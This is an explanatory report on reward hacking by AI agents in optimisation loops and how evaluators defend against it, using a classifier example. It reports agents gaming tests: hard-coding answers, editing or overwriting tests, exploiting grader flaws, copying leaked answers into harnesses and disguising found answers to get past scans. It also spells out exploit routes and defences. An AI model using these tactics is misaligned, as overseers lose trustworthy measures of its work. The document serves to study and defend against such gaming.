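- Moving all building and grading to the outside server would make tampering in the sandbox irrelevant, but the agents' code would then run next to the reference answers.
- Checking the hashes of the checking tools is circular if the program that computes the hashes is in the same sandbox.
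- Refusing to grade whenever the isolation fails would let an agent turn every bad grade into an error by breaking the isolation.

In the design Zarov and colleagues chose, the file listing comes from tools inside the sandbox, so an agent that replaced several of them in a coordinated way could still hide its changes. The researchers haven't seen this happen. Every tool call goes into a log outside the sandbox, so a search of that log should reveal it.

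During training, the team merged 305 fixes across the code for 114 environments. Many of these dealt with leaked answers or broken tasks rather than tampering. Many kinds of flaw first came to light in the agents' runs, not in code review, which shows how much an owner can overlook. In one environment, the isolation around submitted programs had never started, and the grader had silently run them with full rights. The team noticed only after finding a submission that broke the task's rules. An owner should therefore test that a protection works, not only that it is switched on.

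### Looking for flaws before an agent does

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an AI system that searches benchmarks for such flaws before anyone relies on the scores. It works out how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, scans the code for known kinds of weakness, then tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the work. It may use only the information and actions available to an agent in an official run.

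BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks. They fall into eight types:

- The agent and the evaluator share an environment.
- The answers come with the test.
- The evaluator runs code or commands that the agent supplies.
- The agent's text can influence an AI judge.
- The answer check accepts loose matches.
- The scoring logic fails to test what it should.
- The evaluator trusts results that the agent could have changed.
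- The agent has permissions that the task doesn't need.

The types of flaw differ in how much damage they do. Most of the 219 flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can make the whole score meaningless. BenchJack reached a near-perfect score on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task, most often by exploiting shared environments and misplaced trust in results. SWE-bench Verified, for example, restores a fixed list of test files before grading, but files the agent has added stay in place and can affect the results. Restoring files therefore works best when the owner also removes any that don't belong.

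These results show what a determined search can find rather than how agents usually behave. Even the model that cheated most in Thaman's tests did so in a small minority of runs. But an optimiser also searches for whatever raises its score, and it may have hundreds of rounds to find a weakness.

Wang, Li and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it searched again. One round of repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, most of the hackable tasks could still be hacked.

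Up to three rounds of repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, but a stronger system might still find one. Zarov and colleagues similarly found during training that closing one route often led their agents to another.

The researchers attribute the difference to how each benchmark was designed. Repairs worked well on benchmarks that already had strong isolation and used fixed rules to grade clearly structured output. Where the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process, changes to the code couldn't separate them. The researchers write that such flaws are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". The classifier's owner therefore has good reason to move the grader out of the agent's folder before the first round, because moving it later would mean rechecking every earlier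 score.

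## Read access: what an agent gains from seeing grader code

Moving the grader out of the agent's folder stops the agent from changing it, but the owner can still give the agent a copy to read. The owner can also show the agent the test messages, their labels, or a list of the messages the classifier got wrong. Each of these helps an honest agent, but most also make it easier to raise the score without improving the classifier.

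### From the task description to the score

| What the agent sees | What an honest agent does with it | Shortcut it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Works out what to build | None that depends on the test |
| Scoring rule in words ("accuracy on 1,000 messages") | Learns that both kinds of error cost the same | Favours the commoner label if that pays |
| Grader code | Matches the expected format and spots bugs | Exploits a mistake or a missing check |
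| Test messages without labels | Checks that the classifier can handle their length and language | Tunes the classifier to these particular messages |
| Expected answers | Learns the labelling conventions and spots wrong labels | Memorises the answers |
| Results for each message | Finds the kinds of message that cause errors | Adds a special case for each failure |
| One total score | Learns whether a change helped | Keeps changes that scored well by luck |

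Letting an agent read the grader code carries a different risk from letting it read the expected answers. If the classifier's grader ignores messages without a prediction, for example, an agent that reads the code could raise the score by leaving the hard messages blank. A careful owner can fix that mistake, but better grader code can't protect the score once the agent has the expected answers.

An agent that has both the test messages and a result for each one can work out all 1,000 labels after a single round, without opening the label file. The classifier chooses between only two labels, so a wrong prediction reveals the right answer. An owner who hides the labels therefore has to withhold these results too, or give them for a separate set of messages.

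### The two arguments

One reason to show the grader is that the task description usually leaves something out. If the grader checks for a requirement that nobody stated, an honest agent can fail despite doing what it was told. An optimiser also needs to know why an attempt failed before it can do better. Finally, people outside the project can find mistakes in a grader only if they can read it.

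The argument for hiding grader code is that an agent can tailor its work to any checks it can see. The score then measures how well the work passes those checks rather than how well it does the task.

Most of these premises hold up when tested, but they apply to different parts of the scorer. For example, the need to diagnose failures is a reason to show the agent what went wrong on practice items, while the danger of fitting is mainly a reason to hide the final test items.

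### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each agent had ten minutes and could read and edit every file in its folder, which held the problem, a solution file, test cases with their expected outputs, and the testing script.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous. In some, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers, and in others a test contradicted the problem statement. On the 145 clear problems, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers to test cases 0.7% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI never. On the nine ambiguous ones, Codex did so four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

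Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the large contrast with the clear problems supports the premise that honest work can fail on unstated requirements. It also shows that revealing the tests doesn't always help. An agent could infer a hidden rule, such as "give the alphabetically first valid answer", from examples and apply it honestly. But when the expected output was arbitrary, an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding it or changing the test, so the remedy is to correct the test.

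*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. Its agents handle a series of requests on the same software project. In the first run, the researchers graded each request inside the agent's own container, so the tests for earlier requests stayed in the project where the agent could read them. In the second, they graded a throwaway copy, and the agent never saw the grading tests. Seeing the tests in the first run had helped the agent notice when a change broke earlier work. It had also revealed names, conventions and function signatures (the inputs each function takes) that the next request assumed.

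An owner could give an agent most of the second kind of help by writing those names and conventions into the task description. The classifier's owner could likewise state that a refund request without criticism doesn't count as a complaint, so the agent needn't learn this from the test labels.

### What an optimiser needs in order to diagnose a failure

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on diagnosis. Its optimiser is a coding agent that rewrites the harness around a fixed language model. After each evaluation, the system saves the harness's code, scores and execution traces (step-by-step records of prompts, tool calls and outputs). The optimiser can read the files from every earlier attempt. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

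Lee and colleagues ran the optimiser on text-classification tasks with three levels of feedback to find out which information mattered. The optimiser could read the earlier code at all three levels.

| Feedback | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The traces made a large difference, while summaries written by a language model added almost nothing, perhaps because a summary may leave out the detail that explains a failure. The result supports the premise that optimisers need to see what went wrong, at least on these tasks.

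However, the traces came from a "search set", a group of tasks for developing the harness, and the optimiser never saw results from the final test set. The experiment therefore supports showing the optimiser detailed results on practice tasks, but it doesn't test whether seeing the grader code helps.

An optimiser of this kind can also run with less access. *HERO* (2026) adapted Meta-Harness to four program-writing benchmarks and kept the evaluation examples and reference answers inaccessible during the search. For the classifier, the owner could set aside 500 labelled training messages for practice and show the agent every mistake on those, but return only a total score for the real test.

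### Open, read-only and hidden tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) directly compares different levels of access. It takes tasks from existing coding benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the task description. One version changes a single expected value, and another adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The agent is told to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so a pass almost always means the agent cheated.

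The comparison used 349 tasks from SWE-bench. By default, agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. Under these conditions, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with conflicting tests. Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the tests.

| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
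|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Frequent | Normal |
| Read-only | Less frequent, especially for models that mostly edit tests | Largely preserved |
| Hidden | Close to zero | Lower |

In the read-only condition, the researchers restored any changed tests before scoring. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, because the Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their solutions recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or changed how the program compared values. Read-only access doesn't prevent these methods, because a model only needs to see the test to use them.

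The near-zero rate for hidden tests follows largely from the design, because an agent can't fit its code to a false test it doesn't know about. The few successes came mostly from solutions general enough to handle unexpected tests. The result shows that this kind of cheating depends on seeing the test, but it doesn't show that the agents were less willing to cheat.

Hiding the tests may also reduce honest performance by less than the scores fall. An AI monitor flagged some passing runs on the original tasks, and most of those that Zhong and colleagues examined proved to be real cheating. Hiding the tests would remove those passes too. Being able to read the tests does help an agent with honest work, though, and read-only access kept most of that benefit.

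In another condition, agents could stop and report that a task was faulty, which also reduced cheating. On the tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. An agent that sees the tests can therefore help find mistakes in them if it has a way to report them. All these models are more than a year old, so the rates probably don't describe current agents.

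### When visible tests stop measuring the work

A high score on visible tests can hide large differences in quality. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 substantial programs, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, which checked one feature at a time. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as a user would need them. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping alone, while a hidden one would combine several such operations in a single query.

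Zhao and colleagues define the reward-hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies. Among programs of more than 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points, meaning the program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

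More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. One of the three strategies always kept the attempt with the best visible score, as the loop in the classifier's folder does. This strategy produced the largest gap of the three with Codex, but it did better than the most elaborate strategy with another agent, OpenCode.

Reward hacking may not explain the whole gap. An honest but weak programmer might also build features that work separately and fail together, and the weaker models did have larger gaps. Every agent could see the visible tests, so there is no comparison to show how much of the gap came from seeing them. Some of it clearly did, since one agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Whatever the cause, the owner can no longer use the visible score to tell good programs from bad ones.

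There is less evidence on the effect of seeing the grader code itself. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that an early version of o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that the difference may be because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so.

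METR also mentions that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and used different harnesses. On RE-Bench, staff read every run in the task families where they had found cheating, while on HCAST they relied on an AI monitor to flag suspicious runs. The figure of 43 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of seeing grader code. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without the grader code in view.

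*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists two behaviours that correspond to these two kinds of access. In visible-test overfitting, the agent writes code around particular test inputs or expected outputs. In evaluator-aware patching, it reasons about how the grading works when deciding what to submit. Hiding the test cases addresses the first, but an agent that can read the grader code can still do the second.

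### Withheld tests as a check on fitting

An owner who shows the agent some tests can withhold others to check whether its solution generalises. Gabor and colleagues withheld a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. In principle, a solution fitted to the visible tests should pass those and fail some of the withheld ones.

Of 462 attempts by the three commercial agents, 14 showed this pattern. The researchers then read the 14 solutions.

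| What the solution did | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| A rough method that didn't solve the problem in general | 3 |
| An honest solution that ran too slowly | 3 |
| An honest solution that missed an unusual case | 1 |

Four of the 14 were therefore honest. Each of the four failed only one withheld test, but the number of failures doesn't show whether a solution is honest, because agents often combine a real method with a few hard-coded answers, and such a solution can also pass most of the withheld tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't by itself prove reward hacking.

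The check also missed cases. On the clear problems, three rough solutions by Claude Code passed every test, including the withheld ones, because the test cases covered the problem poorly. Some attempts at hard-coding failed even the visible tests, so they didn't show the expected pattern. An owner who wants only a trustworthy final score can ignore these failed attempts, but a researcher counting attempts to cheat has to include them.

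An AI judge that read the solutions did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the confirmed cases. People reviewed only solutions that an automatic check had flagged and a sample of the rest, so there may have been cases that every method missed. Contest solutions are also short and easy to read. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench projects.

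Testing on withheld messages is still the better way for the classifier's owner to check whether the score can be trusted. If accuracy is much lower on those messages, reading the code can show whether the classifier memorised answers or failed for some innocent reason.

### A public grader and secret test items

Security engineers have long argued over whether to publish the workings of a protection system. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended open design, in which a system relies on secret keys or passwords rather than on attackers not knowing how it works. Keys and passwords are much easier to keep secret. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough.

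For a scorer, this suggests publishing the grader code and scoring rule while keeping the test items and their answers secret. That is a good starting point because outsiders do find errors when they can read a scorer, as BenchJack's search of public benchmarks showed. The classifier's owner could let a colleague review the grader code without revealing any labels.

Reading a grader's code can be enough to beat it without any of the answers, if the code accepts loose matches or relies on a file that the agent can write. A grader differs in this way from a good cipher, whose design gives an attacker no practical help without the key. An AI judge is especially exposed, because an agent that reads the judge's instructions can tailor its output to them.

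Test answers must be predictable to someone with the skill the test measures, whereas a cryptographic key is random and anyone who can predict it has broken the system. The secret items must resemble the practice items closely enough to be fair, so an agent can learn something about them from the practice set without any leak.

Replacing a compromised key is quick, but labelling another 1,000 customer messages may take someone several days. Test items also become less reliable with normal use, as the optimiser's scores gradually reveal the answers.

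Open design also depends on friendly reviewers finding flaws in time to fix them. In an optimisation loop, an agent that reads the grader in round 1 may exploit a flaw in round 2, so the review has to happen before the run starts.

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged a case for more secrecy in a footnote, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in the lecture slides *CSE 127*. Some people, particularly those used to military security, would accept that a system must stay secure even if its design is published, but would still keep the design secret because this makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected. The same reasoning applies to an optimiser, since an agent that has to search for the grader's workings will probably leave more traces than one that finds the code in its folder.

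An owner can have people review the grader and then hide it from the agent during the run. This works only if the agent can't reach a public copy online. The grader should still be robust enough that leaking its code wouldn't make the score unreliable.

### Evo-Bench: reading the answers without touching the scorer

Some designs let the optimiser read the answers but try to control where those answers go next. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can improve a harness for another agent. The optimiser has up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours to work with 160 validation tasks in web research, office work and general assistance. When it finishes, the system freezes the harness and runs it on 448 different tasks.

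The optimiser and the agent it is improving work in separate sandboxes with different permissions.

| Material | Optimiser | Agent being improved |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Read and write | Read-only copy |
| Workbench (notes and scratch files) | Read and write | No access |
| Validation task descriptions | Read | Read, with answers and scoring fields removed |
| Expected answers, scores and the judge's comments | Read | No access |
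| Records of earlier runs | Read | No access |
| Scorers and the rules for combining scores | Run on the host, beyond its control | No access |
| The 448 held-out tasks | No access | Descriptions only, after the harness is frozen |

Each run of the agent starts in a fresh workspace, so it can't find files from another task. The scoring code stays on the host machine, outside both sandboxes, which protects it from tampering. This separation also stops the agent from opening a file of answers. The final evaluation returns nothing to the optimiser, so later edits can't use its result.

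Huang and colleagues say that the optimiser needs this broad access to diagnose failures. Lee and colleagues' results support that claim for the run records, but neither experiment measures how much the expected answers help on their own. Evo-Bench doesn't include a run without them.

The harness is the weak point. For full protection, Evo-Bench would need confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data. But the optimiser has to write the harness, and the agent has to use it. File permissions can't stop the optimiser from copying an answer it has read into code it is allowed to edit. Evo-Bench relies instead on an instruction not to transfer protected information and on checks of the code and the run records.

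*CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the harness of a coding agent while the agent trains. The researchers disabled the route by which the harness could pass hidden tests to the agent, and added a gate to reject any attempt to restore it. In one six-round search, the gate rejected all six proposals for this reason. In the main run, they found no access to hidden tests in the five harnesses that the system accepted. Six proposals are too few to estimate a general rate, and the researchers note that their inspection doesn't rule out other channels.

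The held-out tasks limit the damage, because an answer copied from one of the 160 validation tasks should be of little use on the 448 held-out tasks. Huang and colleagues give enough detail on three of the weaker optimisers to compare the final harness's scores on the two sets.

| Optimiser | Validation score | Held-out score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.4 | 39.4 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.6 | 39.1 | 3.5 |
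| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 | 38.7 | 7.2 |

The starting harness scored 29.7 on the held-out tasks, so most of the improvement carried over. The differences don't prove that any answers leaked, because harmless tuning to the validation tasks or chance could also produce them. Identical versions of one harness varied by 2.2 points on those tasks. Each optimiser also had only one run, so the half-point lead of GPT-5.6 Sol (46.3) over Claude Opus 4.8 (45.8) means very little.

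The held-out tasks protect the number that Huang and colleagues publish, but not the validation scores that guide the optimiser. A harness containing copied answers could still replace a better one, as the leaked classifier did in round 12.

Web access creates a separate risk, because the tasks come from five established benchmarks and some of the answers may be online. NIST cites a Scale AI finding that blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. Evo-Bench can't block all web access because many of its tasks require web research. Instead, it scans the output of web and command tools for signs of benchmark answers. A run scores zero if protected material got through, but not for a failed request.

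An agent could disguise what it has found to get past such a scan, so an AI auditor also reads the complete records. The auditor found this behaviour with only one of the nine optimisers, MiniMax M3. Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero and published the corrected total of 41.4. They don't say how often the auditor misses a case, so the finding that the other eight optimisers were clean depends on the auditor's judgment.

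The held-out tasks also can't show whether the optimiser has learned to make answers look better to the judge without making them more accurate. The same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, grades the tasks that need an AI judge in both sets, and the optimiser can read its comments on the validation tasks. A harness that produced such answers would score higher on both sets, and the two scores would still agree. To check for this, an owner could have people, or a judge that the optimiser has never seen, grade a sample of the held-out answers.

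## What repeated scores reveal about a hidden test

Even if the classifier's owner keeps the grader code, test messages and labels out of the sandbox, the loop needs a score every round, and each score reveals something about the labels. An optimiser that keeps whatever scores well will gradually fit its work to those particular messages, without opening a protected file and without anyone intending it.

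### The best of many guesses

A submission that answers 100 yes-or-no test items at random scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 1,000 such submissions will score about 66%, but only by chance, so it would still get about 50% on new items.

For k submissions and n items, there is a general limit on how high the best score will be on average:

expected best score ≤ 1/2 + √(ln k / 2n)

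| Random submissions | Average best score on 100 items | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 60.7% |
| 100 | 62% | 65.2% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 68.6% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 71.5% |

The formula assumes that the items are independent random draws, that every submission has a true accuracy of one half, and that all the submissions were fixed before anyone saw a score. If the true accuracy is different, that figure replaces the one half. The submissions may resemble each other, which usually lowers the best score.

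The gain from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts, because k appears inside a logarithm. It shrinks faster with the length of the test, but it doesn't vanish. If an optimiser submits 100 classifiers that are all truly 82% accurate and make unrelated errors, the best will score about 85% on the 1,000 test messages. Versions of one classifier tend to make the same errors, so the gain is normally smaller. Still, a lucky 0.85 can make the loop undo later improvements, as the leaked 0.99 did.

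### When each version depends on earlier scores

An optimiser sees its last score before choosing the next change, so its next version depends on the test items. The usual guarantees for a test assume that each submission is independent of those items.

Suppose the optimiser submits 20 versions and the owner answers only "better" or "not better" each time. Each version can depend on the earlier answers, so there is one possible first version but there may be two second versions, four third versions, and so on, for a total of about a million. A guarantee has to cover all of them, since the optimiser could reach any one. With a million in place of 20, the limit on 100 items rises from 62% to 76%. This is a worst case, not a forecast, but it grows with the square root of the number of rounds instead of the square root of that number's logarithm. If the owner gave full scores, there would be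 many more possible sequences of answers.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an older example from statistics, Freedman's paradox. An analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome, then fits a model to them using the same data. The model appears to find a relationship even when none exists.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

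Most current remedies come from two 2015 papers. The methods in both limit what each answer reveals and assume that the test items are independent draws from the population the owner cares about.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout to let an analyst check many ideas against the same protected data. The analyst has full access to a training set. For each idea, an algorithm compares the average result on the training set with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

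Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value until the analyst has used up the budget of overfitted ideas. The number of ideas can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them overfit. However, with the theorem's constants, answering 100 queries to within 5 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of 10, would take about 55 million items. With 1,000 test messages, the owner could use the method as a sensible precaution but couldn't rely on the theorem.

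*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) covers competition leaderboards, where participants submit repeatedly and see their scores. Its method reports a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the method repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.01 and a previous best of 0.82, a classifier that scores 0.825 is reported as 0.82, and one that scores 0.87 is reported as 0.87.

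The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. With k submissions, n items and a suitable margin, the reported best is, with high probability, within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, however the participant chooses the submissions. Under ordinary scoring, the error can grow with √k. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4 with a randomised version.

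The Ladder did little harm to honest competitors. On 1,785 submissions from a real photo-rating contest, it produced almost the same ranking as the organiser's own leaderboard. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so this was more a test of whether the Ladder was usable than of whether it was needed.

A participant with several accounts weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten parallel agents that each get their own Ladder and share what they learn would probably cause the same problem, so an owner should keep a single record of the best score for all of them.

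### What recent systems return to the optimiser

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the Ladder's answer to one bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. They tested this with Claude agents doing machine-learning research on eight datasets. The harness kept the validation examples (those used to compare models) out of the agent's workspace and reserved a separate holdout for checking the results afterwards.

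In this setting, the agents did at least as well with one-bit answers as with full scores. The design limits both the number of queries and the number of reported improvements, because each improvement adds to what the agent could have learned. With 5,000 validation items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin of error is about 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. The same formula gives about 5 and 11 points for the classifier's 1,000 messages, although a tighter calculation can roughly halve the margin when accuracy is high.

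Bertran and colleagues also present evidence that the danger is often smaller than the theory allows. Studies that retested old benchmarks on fresh data found that most of the improvements carried over. They attribute this to successful methods usually being simple to describe. To test this explanation, they condensed an agent's strategy into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave a new agent only that prompt and the training data. The new agent largely matched the original performance, so the strategy couldn't have depended on much detail about the validation set.

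The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, and the advantage disappeared when a new agent worked from a short prompt. The researchers changed both access and instructions, so we can't separate the two effects. The result still suggests that an owner should block access to the validation files before addressing the risk from repeated scores.

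Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply a similar idea to self-improving agents. Their method, REUSE, gives the optimiser only the decision to accept or reject each new version. It tests each candidate against the current version on the same items and divides a fixed allowance for error among all the histories the search could follow. If the test items played no part in development and only these decisions reach the optimiser, there is at least a 95% chance (or whatever level the owner sets) that every accepted change is a real improvement. The optimiser can still study its failures on separate practice data without limit.

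The evidence needed for acceptance rises as the search goes on. Suppose the classifier's owner uses REUSE with 1,000 messages, one candidate per round and a 5% error allowance, and the old and new versions differ in correctness on 10% of the messages. By Sun and colleagues' formula, an improvement must be about 3 points to be detected reliably in round 1, 5.4 points in round 10 after two acceptances, and 8.3 points in round 100 after five. The honest improvement from 0.82 to 0.87 would probably pass in the first round but might fail in the tenth.

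The tests of REUSE ran for 200 rounds on a forest-cover classification task, with 2,000 or 10,000 evaluation items. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by some competing methods were not real improvements, while REUSE accepted no such changes. REUSE's final systems performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. False acceptances therefore did little lasting damage to the system here, but they made its record of progress less reliable.

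Other systems rely mainly on a final check. *MemoHarness* (2026) chooses its final harness by validation score, even when an earlier version did better on the evaluation tasks. Choosing the earlier version for its higher evaluation score would have brought back the best-of-many problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that sets aside some test cases at the start and releases only their overall pass rate after each round.

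That system's largest suite had 81 training cases and 19 test cases. An optimisation run raised the training pass rate by 11.1 points and the test pass rate by 10.5 points. The test gain amounts to only two more passes, but the paper presents the result as its one defensible sign of generalisation. The system's other suites set aside four to eight cases for testing, so each case was worth 12 to 25 points. According to the paper, sets this small reveal little beyond gross failure.

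### A perfect score with the files locked

File protection did not stop a Harmony Harness variant from earning a perfect score with insecure code. In this benchmark, an agent completes code that must pass functional tests and block an exploit. The starting harness was scored as doing both on 46.7% of the 30 search tasks, and the variant on all 30. Yu and colleagues discovered that the code was insecure when they inspected the runs.

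The variant differed from Yu and colleagues' normal system in letting the optimiser read the grader's raw error output and in accepting any new harness whose functional pass rate did not fall. They blame the acceptance rule, which relied on scores from the same tasks the optimiser was working on, but the experiment doesn't show how much the raw errors contributed. They also give no held-out score for this variant, so the evidence that its security was false comes from reading the code.

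A different harness, the winner of a separate search, did get a held-out test. It succeeded on 35.0% of 60 new tasks, compared with 43.3% for the starting harness. Chance could explain the five-task gap, but the search had not produced the improvement that its own score suggested.

Their comparison of several optimisers shows how many points of security each one added to the starting harness, averaged over three runs with 30 tasks in each group.

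| Optimiser | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar bug types | New tasks, unfamiliar bug types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |
| DGM | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta-Harness, both goals | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +13.3 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Meta-Harness, functionality only | +3.3 | −6.7 | −3.4 |

One task is worth 3.3 points, so the small differences mean little. DGM's loss of its whole gain is more significant, especially since it happened even on familiar types of bug. Yu and colleagues found that several DGM harnesses contained assumptions about the search tasks, such as that every bug was one kind of memory error. Harmony Harness kept more than half of its gain on both sets of new tasks, so a high search score can reflect real progress.

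### Repeated attempts and real improvement

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that researchers often improve a harness on a benchmark and then report its score on the same tasks. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work, into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the evolved harness scored 63.2% on the final test, the same as the starting harness.

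They interpret this as severe overfitting, but their other results show that there was little improvement to lose. When the search and the test used the same tasks, the evolved harness raised the average single-attempt success rate only from 67.6% to 69.7%. A test of 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of two points.

The larger apparent gain came from repeated attempts. Over five rounds of evolution, the agents solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once. With the starting harness left unchanged, five independent attempts per task solved 82.0%. The solutions passed the tests, but they don't show that the harness improved. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes dividing a reported gain into detected overfitting, the benefit of extra computation, and a remainder, which is an upper limit on the improvement that would carry over to new tasks.

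Wang and colleagues had better results on long games. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness as it played raised its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, from 43.3 to 77.5. They aimed to do well on each game rather than to build a harness for new ones, so the result doesn't measure generalisation.

### Reviewing a change before scoring it

Even a held-out set used once can fail to reveal a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark. Suppose all the complaints in the classifier's data came through a web form that adds the same header line. A classifier that looks for that line would do well on the held-out messages too, but fail on complaints sent by email. *Bad Genius* (2026) recommends keeping the held-out tasks but also changing how the test presents them, to see how much of the gain remains.

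Another approach is to look for such shortcuts before a change gets a score. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that builds harnesses to protect agents from malicious instructions. A separate AI reviewer reads each proposed harness and a description of what it must protect, but not the search tasks, earlier results or the optimiser's reasoning. The reviewer considers whether a simple change, such as renaming a file or rewording a request, would defeat a rule. If so, the optimiser has to revise the rule before the harness is scored, so a narrow rule can't earn a high score and influence later rounds.

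Harnesses that pass the review go through increasingly broad tests on the search tasks, and Li and colleagues use the held-out tasks only for the final evaluation. On one benchmark, the finished harnesses cut the success rate of direct attacks from 50.9% to 12.6%, while the agents' success at ordinary work fell by 3.3 points. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the review contributed.

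Yu and colleagues also use an AI reviewer to look for overfitting, and they too don't show it the evidence from individual tasks. They worry that a reviewer who sees a real failure can justify almost any edit that fixes it. They treat the review as a first screen that uses few resources and still rely on held-out tasks, because a reviewer may recognise only the kinds of overfitting that someone has thought of.

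## Refused access attempts as evidence

Suppose the agent working on the classifier tries to open the test labels in round 7, and the sandbox blocks it. The agent then makes a legitimate improvement and scores 0.87. An agent that never tried to open the labels could have made the same improvement and got the same score, so a reviewer can tell the two runs apart only by reading the log.

The score of 0.87 is sound in both cases, because neither agent obtained any labels. But the attempt may show that the first agent looks for answers when it can, and the next sandbox it works in may have a gap. *FrogNano* separates these two concerns by judging each suspicious act twice. An act is "present" if there is enough evidence that the agent did it, and "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the score. Weakening a test that the grader will overwrite anyway is present but not effective. A blocked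 attempt to read the answers would also be present but not effective, provided the agent was actually seeking them.

### What to log

| Field | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Round 7, 14:02:31 | Whether the attempt came before or after a warning or a failed test |
| Process | The training script, and the program that started it | Whether the agent's code made the request or some background program did |
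| Path | The name requested and the file it leads to | Whether the agent asked for the labels or for something that happened to lead there |
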